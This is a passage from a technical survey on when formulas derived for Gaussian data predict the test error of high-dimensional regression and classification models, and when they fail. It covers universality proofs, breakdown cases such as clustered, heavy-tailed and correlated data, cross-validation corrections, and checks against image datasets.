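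This two-stage process also reproduces grokking, in which test error drops suddenly, long after training error has fallen. With d = 5000, the GeLU neuron never learned the target at n/d = 5. It took about 300 steps at n/d = 10 and about 100 at n/d = 15. At n/d = 50 it learned quickly, with little overfitting first. The delay is longest just above the threshold because the negative eigenvalue has barely separated from the bulk. Montanari and Wang prove the result about the Hessian, but the claim that the Hessian controls later training is a hypothesis supported by simulations.

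### Longer training and deeper networks

The analysis relies on dynamical mean-field theory, which describes gradient descent exactly for any number of steps that stays fixed as n and d grow. The theory replaces the thousands of weights in each neuron with a single random variable and updates its distribution at each step. The computation required depends on the number of steps and neurons, but not on n or d. However, escaping along the Hessian takes a number of steps that grows like log d, so the theory does not cover it.

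Ba and colleagues observed that the Gaussian approximation for trained features can also fail after many training steps on the first layer, even with a small step size. In their proofs, they draw a fresh sample to avoid the dependence created by training both layers on the same data.

Exact results for deeper networks usually have other limitations. Dynamical mean-field theory can follow all the layers of an infinitely wide network, but Bhandarkar and Hanin note that it typically holds the dataset fixed instead of letting n and d grow. It also describes the learned features only implicitly, through equations that must be solved numerically. Liao and Mahoney extend deterministic equivalents to deep nonlinear networks, starting from random weights.

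Another approach is to ask how many examples the best possible learner would need, whatever its running time. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) studies targets that are wide networks. For a target with two layers of features and k₁ units in the first, learning starts only when n is of order k₁d, the number of first-layer weights. At that point, the learner's estimates of the first layer and of the most important second-layer features suddenly improve together. This calculation does not determine whether gradient descent can do the same with a similar number of examples.

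## Why can formulas derived for Gaussian data hold for other data?

Most of the formulas so far assume Gaussian inputs, yet some are accurate on clearly non-Gaussian data, such as the genetic data that Sur and Candès simulated. A linear model uses an input x only through the score w·x, which is a sum of d terms. If all the terms are small, a central limit theorem can make the sum nearly Gaussian even though x is not.

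Suppose the coordinates of x are independent fair signs, +1 or −1. If all d weights equal 1/√d and d is large, the score w·x is approximately standard normal. If w = (1, 0, …, 0), the score is +1 or −1. When w has length 1, the score's excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution, is −2 times the sum of the fourth powers of the weights. With d = 1000, this gives −0.002 for equal weights and −2 for a single non-zero weight. If one weight accounts for half the squared length of w and the others share the rest equally, it is about −0.5.

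Whether a model's scores are approximately Gaussian therefore depends on its weights as well as the data. Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, define a domain of Gaussianity, a set of weight vectors whose scores are all approximately Gaussian. When the data have independent coordinates, this set can include every vector of bounded length whose largest entry is below some threshold that tends to zero.

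### Swapping one example at a time

The central limit theorem applies to weights chosen without looking at x, but trained weights depend on every training example. Training pulls each fitted score towards its label, so the fitted scores are generally not Gaussian even when the inputs are. *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (Hu and Lu, 2020) shows this in simulations of logistic regression with n = 1800, where the scores depart further from normality as the ridge penalty shrinks.

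Hu and Lu avoid the problem with a method that Jarl Lindeberg used in 1922 to prove the central limit theorem. They start from the original training set and replace its feature vectors with Gaussian ones, one example at a time. Let Φₖ be the minimum of the training objective, summed over examples, after k replacements. For n examples, Φ₀ is the minimum for the original data and Φₙ is the minimum for the Gaussian data. The proof bounds the change in Φₖ at each replacement.

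At step k, the old vector and its Gaussian replacement join the same n − 1 other examples. Let u be the score that the new vector gets from weights trained on those others. Adding the vector raises the minimum by approximately

M(u) = min over z of [ℓ(z) + (z − u)²/(2c)].

The first term is the loss on the added example, and the second is the cost of disturbing the fit to the others. The best z is the fitted score from the proximal equation for logistic regression, and c is the same effective step as there. Two facts make the average of M nearly equal for the old vector and the new one:

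- c is a quadratic form that stays close to its mean, and the mean depends only on the covariance, which the two vectors share.
- The weights behind u do not depend on the added vector, so the central limit theorem applies to u. Because the label depends on the input as well, Hu and Lu prove a joint version for u and the true score.

A single swap can change Φ by an amount of order 1, which changes the training error by order 1/n. Over n swaps, these changes could add up to order 1. But when averaged over the swapped example, the change in Φ is only of order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. The average changes in training error therefore add up to order 1/√n, and the squared changes add up to order 1/n. With n = 10,000 and ignoring constants, the bound on the total average change falls from 1 to 0.01.

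The swap compares only training errors. To find the test error, Hu and Lu add s times another quantity to the objective, where s is small. One such quantity is wᵀΣw, the variance of the test score. The derivative of the minimum objective value with respect to s, at s = 0, equals the added quantity at the trained weights. Since the original and Gaussian problems have the same limiting minimum for every small s, their derivatives at s = 0 also have the same limit, provided the limiting minimum is differentiable there. The variance of the test score and its covariance with the true score then determine the test error.

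### Same error, Gaussian score, Gaussian weights

*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* separates three claims that researchers have all called universality:

- **Same error:** replacing the inputs with Gaussian ones leaves the limiting error unchanged.
- **Gaussian test score:** the score ŵ·x of a new input has a normal distribution in the limit.
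- **Gaussian weights:** the trained weights vary between training sets like a Gaussian vector.

The Gaussian formula for test error can hold even when the test scores are not Gaussian. For example, suppose we fit least squares to inputs whose coordinates are independent fair signs (±1). Let y = x₁ + ε, where ε is normal with variance σ² = 0.25, and let n = 2d, so γ = d/n = 1/2. For given inputs, the trained weights are a linear function of the noise, so they are exactly Gaussian. The excess test error is σ²γ/(1 − γ) = 0.25, the same as for Gaussian inputs. But the test score is x₁ plus a normal error with standard deviation 0.5, so its distribution has two peaks, at −1 and +1.

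Squared loss explains why the error is the same even though the score is not Gaussian. For ℓ(z) = (y − z)²/2, the minimisation in M gives

M(u) = (y − u)²/(2(1 + c)).

With a linear target, the mean of (y − u)² is σ² + (w − w*)ᵀΣ(w − w*), where w is the weight vector that produces u, so it depends on the inputs only through their covariance. Swapping in Gaussian data therefore requires only that c stay close to its mean, and no central limit theorem is needed. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown* includes a simulation with d = 30, n = 50 and coordinates with two-peaked distributions. Gaussian data predicted the error correctly for squared loss, but not for a loss that included some absolute error.

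Models can have the same squared error on Gaussian and non-Gaussian data but differ on other measures of performance. If the least-squares model in the example is used to predict only the sign of x₁, it is wrong for 2.3% of fair-sign inputs and 14.8% of Gaussian inputs. The weights are equally accurate in both cases, but a Gaussian x₁ is often close to zero, where a small error flips the sign. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) therefore also compares classifiers trained on the original data with classifiers trained on the Gaussian data, using the same test set for both. It identifies squared loss as the key to making them equally accurate.

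For general convex losses, *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown* derives an approximation to the test score,

ŵ·x ≈ μ·x + αZ,

where μ is the average of the trained weights over training sets, Z is an independent standard normal number, and α measures how much the weights vary. The score is thus Gaussian only if μ·x is. The derivation assumes Gaussian weights and an unproved extension of the min-max theorem to non-Gaussian inputs. The assumption about the weights is plausible because, at the minimum, the gradient of the penalty balances an average of n weakly dependent terms, ℓᵢ′(zᵢ)xᵢ. The paper's authors know of no empirical counterexample to it in the proportional regime.

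### What each theorem assumes

Later theorems cover data that fall into classes. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (Dandi, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) replaces each class with its own Gaussian. *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data…* (Seddik, Louart and colleagues, 2020) does the same for images from generative networks, but proves a result about inner products instead of trained weights.

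| Source | Data | What the Gaussian replacement must match | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeed and Montanari | Independent coordinates mixed by Σ^(1/2) | Overall mean and covariance | Largest entry of Σ^(1/2)w tends to zero |
| Hu and Lu | Random features of Gaussian inputs | Mean and covariance of the features, and their covariance with the true score | No output weight far above the typical size |
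| Saeed and Montanari | Neural tangent features of Gaussian inputs | Mean and covariance of the features | No dominant direction when the weights form a matrix |
| Dandi and colleagues | Mixtures of classes | Mean and covariance of each class | Score nearly Gaussian within each class |
| Seddik and colleagues | Mixtures of concentrated vectors | Mean and covariance of each class | None |

Hu and Lu prove that the linear-plus-noise replacement is valid for random features. Gerace and colleagues had used it with general convex losses without a proof. Because the first-layer directions are nearly perpendicular, the features depend on one another weakly enough for a central limit theorem to hold. Hu and Lu also prove, instead of assuming, that the largest output weight is at most a power of log p times the typical size. Their proof requires a smooth convex loss, a strongly convex penalty such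 as ridge, and a smooth odd activation. This excludes ReLU, but in their simulations with d = 200 and n = 600, ReLU features and their Gaussian replacements gave very similar errors.

Saeed and Montanari allow nonconvex losses. Changing one example can then make the best weights jump, so bounding the change in the weights no longer works. They instead change all the examples gradually, following sin(t)X + cos(t)G from the Gaussian data G to the original data X, and track a smooth approximation to the minimum. If every weight vector that training may choose lies in the domain of Gaussianity, the two datasets have the same limiting training error. For the test errors to be equal too, the problem must meet further conditions, such as having a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty.

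Restricting the weights in advance is a strong assumption, and *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown* argues that it effectively assumes a Gaussian test score. Saeed and Montanari remove the restriction in some cases, including unpenalised models with more parameters than examples. In such models, many weight vectors give the same fitted scores, so if one of bounded length minimises the loss, another with only small entries does too. They also fitted a non-convex model to 200 examples without restricting the weights, and its training and test errors were close to those on Gaussian data.

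A result for neural tangent features shows how different the feature distribution can be from a Gaussian with the same covariance. A network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has 10,000 first-layer derivatives, all of them functions of the same 100 numbers. The feature vectors therefore lie on a 100-dimensional surface, and a Gaussian vector with the same covariance has probability zero of landing on it. The training errors still agree in the limit if the weights, arranged as a 100-by-100 matrix, have a small enough operator norm. The theorem assumes that the sample count n grows in proportion to d², where d is the number of inputs, as the number of features does. It also restricts the activation function to simplify the proof.

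### Data with classes

A single Gaussian is a poor replacement for data labeled by class, because it has no classes. Dandi and colleagues therefore replace each class with its own Gaussian, which has the same mean and covariance as that class. The distribution of test scores can then have a separate peak for each class, as long as the scores within each class are nearly Gaussian.

Dandi and colleagues prove this condition for random features of Gaussian mixtures, if no output weight is too large. The mean of a class shifts the input to each neuron by a fixed amount, which is equivalent to giving that neuron a slightly different activation function. The central limit theorem for random features allows activations to differ between neurons, so it still applies. They also show that, under further conditions, the test errors agree and, for some convex problems, so does the distribution of the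 trained weights.

The same reasoning suggests that images from a conditional generative network, which turns Gaussian noise and a class label into an image, should behave like a Gaussian mixture. Dandi and colleagues did not prove the central limit theorem for trained generators, but in a simulation, logistic and ridge regression on random features had nearly the same errors for generated images of clothing as for a mixture of ten Gaussians.

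### Concentrated vectors

Seddik and colleagues use a property that they can establish for generated images. A random vector x is concentrated if every function f that changes by no more than the distance x moves satisfies

P(|f(x) − E f(x)| > t) ≤ C e^(−(t/s)^q),

where C, s and q do not depend on the dimension. Standard Gaussian vectors satisfy this with q = 2. If a map stretches distances by at most a factor L, its output satisfies the same bound with s multiplied by L. The coordinates of the output can depend on one another in complicated ways.

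The usual layers of a neural network have a finite stretching factor, which is the operator norm of the weight matrix for a linear layer and 1 for ReLU. So the images that a network generates from Gaussian noise are concentrated, and so are the features that another network computes from them. But the factors multiply, so ten layers that each stretch distances by up to 2 could together stretch them by a factor of 1024. Some generators are trained with a limit on the largest singular value of each weight matrix to keep training stable. Seddik and colleagues show in a simplified model of training that this limit also keeps the overall factor bounded.

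A theorem shows that the matrix of inner products between such examples behaves, to first order, like that of a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances. The theorem doesn't involve trained weights, so it needs no condition on them. It applies most directly to methods that use this matrix, such as spectral clustering and ridge regression.

Concentration alone does not make the test score Gaussian. For example, if g is a standard normal variable, tanh(5g) is concentrated, but most of its values lie near −1 or +1. If a model puts most of its weight on such a coordinate, the distribution of its score has two peaks, so results for losses other than squared loss still require a condition on the weights. Seddik and colleagues' theorem also covers only generated images, so its relevance to photographs depends on how closely the generator imitates them.

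### Gaussian inputs and Gaussian features

Kernel regression is ridge regression on features ψ(x), so one can either model the inputs x as Gaussian or assume that the features behave like Gaussian vectors. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between these two assumptions.

Assuming Gaussian inputs helps calculate the covariance of the features. For many common kernels, Karkada and colleagues approximate the eigenvalue of each polynomial feature by a product of input variances, times a constant that depends on the degree. If the input coordinates x₁ and x₂ have variances 1 and 0.1, the quadratic features built from x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² have eigenvalues in a ratio of about 1 : 0.1 : 0.01. Estimating the feature covariance from a large sample avoids this calculation and does not require Gaussian inputs.

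The assumption about the features justifies using their covariance in the ridge error formula, and it can hold even when the inputs cannot be Gaussian. Pixel values, for instance, are bounded and strongly dependent, but a sum over many features of an image can still be close to normal. With squared loss, the sum does not always need to be close to normal.

The replacement must also preserve the relation between features and target. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, state the general principle as matching the joint mean and covariance of the features and the signal that generates the labels. This may not be enough, even when the inputs are Gaussian. For example, the product x₁x₂ of two independent normal variables is not normal. Wen and colleagues show that such non-Gaussian parts can affect the error when n and p grow like d², the target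 depends on only a few directions, and the training or test loss is not the squared loss.

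## When does replacing data with Gaussian data give the wrong answer?

The proof that swaps one example at a time relies on three properties of the data. The examples are independent, adding any one of them changes the fit by the same effective step c, and the score a new example gets from weights fitted to the other examples is jointly normal with its true score. Squared loss with a linear target does not need the last property. In each known failure of the Gaussian replacement, one of these properties does not hold, and the usual correction keeps the Gaussian formulas but handles the problematic part of the data separately.

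### Data in clusters

Suppose the inputs form several clusters, each normal around its own centre, and the label depends only on w*·x. Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, work out when a single Gaussian can replace the mixture. With a ridge penalty and a loss that treats positive and negative labels alike, it can do so if w* is unrelated to the cluster centres, as a randomly chosen w* would be, and all clusters share one covariance. The trained weights then have almost no component along the centres, so an input's cluster does not shift its score.

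The first condition fails when the target lines up with the cluster centres. Suppose the centres are m and −m, each cluster has identity covariance, and we fit ridge regression to y = w*·x + ε. Pesce and colleagues derive a closed-form factor that corrects the single-Gaussian error. The factor is 1 − (w*·m)²A, where A depends on the penalty, the noise, γ and the lengths of m and w*. For example, suppose ‖m‖ = 2, w* has length 1 and points along m, n = 2d, λ = 1 and σ² = 0.25. A single Gaussian with identity covariance predicts an excess test error of 0.38, but the true limit is 0.26.

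The general ridge formula gives exactly the same correction if Σ = I + mmᵀ, the covariance of the whole mixture. The Gaussian replacement therefore fails in this example only because its covariance omits the spread between the clusters. The correction vanishes as λ → 0 with n > d, because the error of ordinary least squares doesn't depend on the covariance or the target.

For classification, Gaussian data can give the wrong answer even when it matches the full covariance. With the same clusters, the true score w*·x has peaks at −2 and 2, and only 6% of inputs lie within 0.5 of the boundary between positive and negative scores. A normal score with the same variance puts 18% there, so the Gaussian problem has many more ambiguous examples. Using one Gaussian per cluster and averaging the fixed-point equations over clusters corrects this. Pesce and colleagues derive these equations by the replica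 method and say that an existing proof for a similar problem would carry over, but they do not write it out. In their simulations with d = 500 and n = 600, the training errors of ridge and logistic regression moved away from the single-Gaussian prediction as w* turned towards m, and followed the mixture formula.

Unequal covariances break the second condition because the effective step c then depends on the example's cluster. This failure can be hard to notice from the training error. For least squares with n > d, the residuals are the projection of the label noise onto n − d directions, so the training error is σ²(1 − γ) for any clusters, even though the test error depends on them.

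### Non-Gaussian directions that carry the label

In many classification problems the label is the cluster itself. Mai and Liao study this case in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*. An input of class y = ±1 is a sum of d independent factors,

x = Σₖ (y sₖ + eₖ) vₖ,

where the vₖ are fixed vectors and each eₖ is symmetric noise with variance 1. Only a few factors are informative, meaning that sₖ > 0. The others are pure noise.

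The test score then behaves like ya + Σ bₖeₖ + τZ, where the sum runs over the informative factors, Z is standard normal, and a, bₖ and τ are constants that solve a set of fixed-point equations. The pure-noise factors each contribute little, so by a central limit theorem their sum is approximately τZ, whatever their distributions. The weight on an informative factor does not shrink as d grows, so the distribution of its noise still affects the distribution of the score. Mai and Liao prove that a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances gives the right error if and only if the noise in every informative factor is Gaussian.

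They illustrate this with d = 200, n = 600 and one informative factor. Making the 199 noise factors uniform doesn't change the distribution of test scores, but making the noise in the informative factor uniform does, even though the other 199 factors are then exactly Gaussian.

With squared loss, training on the real data or on the Gaussian mixture gives equally accurate classifiers, provided both are tested on the same data. This is because the equations for the trained weights contain the average of ℓ′(z)eₖ, where z is the fitted score. For squared loss, ℓ′(z) is a linear function of the held-out score, so this average depends only on the variance of eₖ. For logistic loss, ℓ′(z) is nonlinear, so the average, and therefore the weights, depend on the whole distribution of eₖ.

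This protection has a drawback, because a classifier trained with squared loss cannot exploit the shape of an informative factor's distribution. Take two informative factors with signals 1.5 and 0.5, as in one of Mai and Liao's simulations, and let e₁ be +1 or −1 with equal probability and e₂ be normal. The first factor is 0.5 or 2.5 in one class and −0.5 or −2.5 in the other, so its sign alone identifies the class. With unlimited data, squared loss weights the two factors 3 to 1, just as it would for Gaussian data. It misclassifies 1.1% of inputs, because the second factor sometimes outweighs the first when the first is only ±0.5. Unpenalised logistic regression puts essentially all its weight on the first factor and makes no errors.

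In the simulation, with n = 800 and d = 200, logistic regression was more accurate than squared loss with its best ridge penalty. It was not more accurate on the matching Gaussian mixture, which agrees with earlier proofs that squared loss is optimal there. It is therefore worth checking whether the features that separate the classes are close to normal within each class before using those proofs to choose a loss. Mai and Liao leave open which loss is best for other data and whether the answer depends on n/d, as it does in robust regression.

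### A signal part plus Gaussian noise

Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues extend this picture to more general data in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*. They approximate the test score by ŵ·x ≈ μ·x + αZ, where μ is the average of the trained weights and αZ is noise that is always Gaussian. The signal term μ·x keeps whatever distribution the data have in the direction of μ.

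To correct the Gaussian theory, they put this score into the fixed-point equations in place of a normal one. With z = prox(μ·x + αZ) and penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², the equations for inputs with mean zero are

λμ = −E[xℓ′(z)],

α² = E[ℓ′(z)²] tr[(ΣQ)²]/n,

c = tr[ΣQ]/n, where Q = (νΣ + λI)⁻¹ and ν = E[Zℓ′(z)]/α.

The first equation has d unknowns, one for each coordinate of μ, so it is harder to solve than the Gaussian version. Structure in the data can reduce the number of unknowns. For two classes centred at m and −m with Gaussian noise of covariance C, Yaakoubi and colleagues show that μ is a multiple of (λI + νC)⁻¹m, which leaves one unknown in place of d.

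Their simulation with two-peaked inputs (d = 30, n = 50) shows what a change of loss can do. The target is linear with added noise, and the model minimises the loss

(1 − η)(y − z)² + η|y − z|

plus a ridge penalty. The Gaussian prediction of the test error is correct at η = 0, where the loss is squared error, and wrong once η is positive.

The residual explains the difference. Before an example joins the training set, its residual is

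ε + (w* − μ)·x − αZ.

The middle term is signal that the penalty prevents the model from fitting, and it has the same two peaks as the data if w* is concentrated on a few coordinates. Suppose this term equals +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. A normal variable with the same mean and variance has a mean absolute value of 0.40 instead of 0.50. Squared loss depends only on the variance, but absolute error also depends on the shape of the distribution. Without a penalty, and with symmetric noise and a symmetric loss, μ equals w* and the middle term disappears. This is why unpenalised robust regression can have the same error on non-Gaussian inputs as on Gaussian ones.

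The general theory still depends on the conjecture that the min-max theorem extends to non-Gaussian inputs, and on the reduced problem having a stable solution. For the full distribution of the score, it also assumes that the trained weights are Gaussian. Yaakoubi and colleagues say a proof of this last assumption is in preparation. They prove that the trained weights concentrate, but under smoothness conditions that absolute error does not satisfy, so their own example with η > 0 does not meet the formal assumptions. For squared loss with a linear target, the standard resolvent argument gives the same answer without the conjecture.

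### When samples and features grow like d²

The Gaussian replacement can fail even when the inputs are exactly Gaussian. When n is proportional to d, a random features model cannot learn the quadratic part of its target, so that part affects its predictions only as noise. When n and p are of order d², the quadratic part does enter the predictions, and a quadratic function of Gaussian inputs need not be close to Gaussian.

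Wen and colleagues explain this with regression on all the quadratic features, (xᵢ² − 1)/√2 and xᵢxⱼ, of which there are d(d + 1)/2. Arrange the weights in a symmetric d-by-d matrix B, so that the prediction is (xᵀBx − tr B)/√2. In the eigenvectors of B this becomes

b₁(G₁² − 1)/√2 + … + b_d(G_d² − 1)/√2,

where the bₖ are the eigenvalues and the Gₖ are independent standard normal numbers. If many eigenvalues are of similar size, the sum is nearly normal. With d = 50 and equal eigenvalues, its excess kurtosis is 0.24. If B has only one non-zero eigenvalue, the prediction is a shifted chi-squared variable, with excess kurtosis 12.

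Now let the target depend on a single direction β, as y = (G² − 1)/√2 with G = β·x. Ridge regression returns a fraction a of the true matrix plus an error matrix whose largest eigenvalue tends to zero. A central limit theorem applies to the error but not to the signal, so the prediction is approximately

a(G² − 1)/√2 + τZ.

The Gaussian replacement swaps (G² − 1)/√2 for a standard normal variable. This preserves the means, the covariances and the squared error, (1 − a)² + τ², but it can change the classification error. The true target is positive only when |G| > 1, which happens 32% of the time, while its replacement is positive half the time. A rule that always answers "negative" is therefore wrong for 32% of real inputs and 50% of Gaussian ones.

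Wen and colleagues compared two targets in simulations with ReLU features, d = 50 and n = 1250. One was a cubic polynomial of a single direction, and the other was a polynomial with random coefficients and the same variance at each degree. The Gaussian prediction was correct for the random polynomial with every combination of training and test losses they tried, but for the single-direction polynomial it was correct only when both losses were squared error.

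Their correction, the conditional Gaussian model, keeps the important direction as it is and replaces the rest. Let s = β·x, let tⱼ = uⱼ·β be the overlap between β and the first-layer direction of feature j, and let c₀, c₁, c₂ be the Hermite coefficients of the activation. Feature j becomes

c₀ + c₁tⱼs + c₂tⱼ²(s² − 1)/√2 + a Gaussian term independent of s.

The new term is the one with s² − 1. Its coefficient is tiny for any one feature, since tⱼ² is about 1/d, but its overall effect depends on the sum of tⱼ⁴ over all features. That sum is about 3p/d², which vanishes when p is proportional to d and stays fixed when p is proportional to d². If the target depends on three directions, the model must include six such quadratic terms among thousands of Gaussian features, and the min-max theorem still applies to the Gaussian part.

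Wen and colleagues prove that the conditional model gives the right training error and, under further conditions, the right test error. The theorem covers smooth convex losses with a ridge penalty, and polynomial activations whose linear coefficient c₁ shrinks slowly with d. It does not cover ReLU, although the simulations suggest that it could be extended to do so. The correction also changes the threshold at which a classifier can fit its training data perfectly. In simulations with d = 50 and n = 1125, the conditional model located this threshold accurately for single-direction targets, and the fully Gaussian model did not.

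### Inputs of varying length

The effective step c differs between clusters when their covariances are unequal. If input lengths vary widely, c differs from one example to the next, and Gaussian data then gives the wrong error even for squared loss with a linear target.

Let x = √g Σ^(1/2)z, where z is a standard normal vector and g is an independent positive number with mean 1. The covariance of x is still Σ, but its squared length is proportional to g. (For a Gaussian vector with identity covariance and d = 500, the squared length varies by only about 6%.) When one example is deleted from the training set, the quadratic form qᵢ = xᵢᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ/n is now close to gᵢδ instead of δ. Repeating the leave-one-out derivation with this change gives

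R̄ = (ωΣ + λI)⁻¹, with ω = E[g/(1 + gδ)] and δ = tr[ΣR̄]/n.

The effective penalty is κ = λ/ω. When g = 1, this reduces to the earlier fixed-point equation. Because g/(1 + gδ) levels off as g increases, mixing long and short inputs always makes ω smaller, and so κ larger, than with inputs of constant length. *Distributed linear regression by averaging* (2018) states the λ = 0 version, in which the sample covariance is equivalent to a rescaled Σ.

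For least squares with n > d, the excess test error is σ²γ/ω, where ω solves E[g/(ω + γg)] = 1. Suppose n = 2d and g is 0.1 or 1.9 with equal probability. Then ω is about 0.22, compared with 0.5 for constant length, and the excess error rises from σ² to 2.29σ². The short inputs carry little information about the weights, so the training set behaves as if it were smaller. The failure with unequal covariances includes this case, since two clusters with the same centre and covariances 0.1I and 1.9I give the same result.

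The correction is simpler for minimum-norm regression with more dimensions than examples and Σ = I. The error from the missing directions stays the same, because rescaling the inputs doesn't change their span. The error from label noise becomes E[1/g] times σ²/(γ − 1), because fitting a noisy label on a short input takes large weights. In the two-length example, E[1/g] is 5.3.

Heavy-tailed data, in which very large values are far more common than under a normal distribution, often have this form. *Heavy-Tailed Principal Component Analysis* (2026) notes that a random scale times a Gaussian vector covers both the multivariate t-distribution and the alpha-stable laws used for impulsive noise in communications and finance. For a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have identity covariance, E[1/g] is 3, so the noise part of the minimum-norm error triples. With still heavier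 tails, the covariance may not exist, so there is no matching Gaussian. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) uses the replica method to derive exact errors for classifying mixtures of such distributions, including those with power-law tails and no finite covariance.

The distribution of z matters much less than that of g. Mai and Liao describe results by El Karoui for such vectors, in which the limiting sample eigenvalues and, for Σ = I, the error of ridge-penalised regression depend on the distribution of the scale g but not on that of z. So we can still replace z with a Gaussian vector if we keep the lengths.

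### Examples that depend on one another

Successive measurements from one patient or one sensor are rarely independent. Let T be the n-by-n matrix of correlations between examples, and let X = T^(1/2)ZΣ^(1/2), where Z has independent standard normal entries. Rotating X into the eigenbasis of T makes its rows independent, with squared lengths proportional to the eigenvalues of T. The rotation does not change Σ̂, so the formulas for inputs of varying length still apply, with the eigenvalues t of T in place of g.

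Suppose, for instance, that the examples come in pairs with correlation 0.9, such as two nearly identical photographs. Half the eigenvalues of T are then 0.1 and half are 1.9. With n = 2d and independent label noise, least squares again has an excess error of 2.29σ², compared with σ² for independent examples.

Generalised cross-validation can also fail, because it divides the training error by the square of one average factor and so assumes that all examples have similar influence on their own fit. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses a separate factor for each example, so it stays accurate when lengths vary, but it fails for pairs because the partner of the deleted example remains in the training set. The table gives the limits for least squares with n = 2d, in units of σ² and including label noise.

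| Training data | Actual test error | Generalised cross-validation | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equal length | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Independent, g = 0.1 or 1.9 | 3.29 | 2.00 | 3.29 |
| Pairs with correlation 0.9, independent noise | 3.29 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Pairs with correlation 0.9, noise correlated too | 3.29 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

In the last row, both estimates are below σ², the minimum possible error on independent new data. The partner's label contains nearly the same noise as the deleted label, so a model that has fitted this noise appears to predict well.

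*Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* gives exact errors for arbitrary correlations between examples and a corrected estimator, CorrGCV, for the case in which the noise has the same correlations as the inputs. The leave-one-out argument shows why a correction is possible. After the rotation, an example with eigenvalue t has a held-out squared error of t times the test error, and training divides it by (1 + tδ)². Therefore

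test error ≈ training error / average of t/(1 + tδ)²,

where the average runs over the eigenvalues of T. The value of δ follows from the training inputs, because the average of 1/(1 + tδ) must equal 1 − tr[Σ̂R]/n. In the last row of the table, the training error is 0.218σ² and the average is 0.066, which gives the correct 3.29σ².

The correction requires knowing T, for instance from a model of how fast correlations in a time series decay. It also assumes that the noise has the same correlations as the inputs. If the noise is independent, the training error mixes σ² and the excess error in proportions that vary with t, so dividing by a single factor cannot recover their sum. A separate test set from the same period as the training data does not solve the problem, because its points are correlated with the training examples and the measured error underestimates the error in the distant future.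 The same paper calculates this bias and extends its estimator to such test points, again assuming that the correlations are known.

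## How well do the predictions match real datasets?

On image datasets, the Gaussian formulas usually predict the test error of ridge regression well, but they often fail for logistic regression and for the fraction of images that a model misclassifies. Some tests compute the predictions from the training set alone, others from the covariance of the features over a whole dataset, and others from only the covariance of the raw pixels and a polynomial approximation to the target.

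### Predicting from the training set alone

Generalised cross-validation needs the least information, since it multiplies the training error by a factor that depends only on the training inputs. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) tested it on ridge regression with features from ResNets. An image's features were the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, as in the neural tangent kernel, but the networks had ordinary width. Some networks had random weights, and others were already trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The regressions used five other datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), Flowers-102 and Food-101.

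More than 90% of the estimates had both absolute and relative errors of at most 0.09. They were nearly perfect when nλ was large and slightly less accurate when it was small. They also stayed accurate when the training error was far below the test error, a gap that could not occur if the classical approximation Σ̂ ≈ Σ held.

Two simpler predictors did worse. The first, Dobriban and Wager's formula for a target with no preferred direction, uses only the eigenvalues. Wei and colleagues fitted the formula's signal strength and noise level to the observed test errors, so its results are the best it could achieve. The second is ‖ŵ‖/√n, which appears in many classical bounds on test error. The table gives each predictor's correlation with the actual test error. The last two columns give the exponent α for which the error of optimally tuned ridge regression falls as n^(−α).

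| Dataset and network | Cross-validation | Eigenvalues only | Weight norm | Measured α | α from cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, random ResNet-18 | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 | 0.166 | 0.192 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 | 0.162 | 0.182 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 | – | – |
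| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 | 0.099 | 0.085 |

The weight norm consistently predicts the wrong direction of change in test error. On Fashion-MNIST with a random ResNet-18, ‖ŵ‖/√n rose with n while the test error of minimum-norm regression fell. When labels are nearly noiseless, ŵ is the projection of w* onto the span of the training inputs, so each new example reveals more of w*. Since ‖ŵ‖ kept growing faster than √n, w* must have a very large norm. Wei and colleagues suggest treating this norm as effectively infinite, which makes any bound that contains ‖w*‖ useless. The ridge error formula avoids this problem because it depends on w* only through the products sₖwₖ², whose sum is the mean squared label. That sum is at most 1 when the labels are coded as 0 and 1.

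A target with a very large norm can be impossible to distinguish from label noise. Suppose y = w*·x + ε, where ε is label noise. Now suppose the input has one more coordinate, equal to √t ε for a small t, with a true weight of 1/√t. The labels are then an exact linear function of the longer input. As t goes to zero, the extra coordinate becomes too small for ridge regression to use, so the model's predictions approach those it would make on the original noisy problem. This is why formulas for noisy data can also apply to nearly noiseless datasets such as CIFAR-10, where fewer than 1% of labels are wrong.

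Wei and colleagues prove that the error of generalised cross-validation is at most of order 1/(λ√n), up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. The proof assumes that the sample resolvent follows its deterministic equivalent. They could not check this assumption directly, because Σ and w* are unknown, but they confirmed that two of its consequences agree with each other on the data. The random matrix results behind the assumption require λ to stay bounded away from zero, whereas a natural choice in practice is λ of order 1/n.

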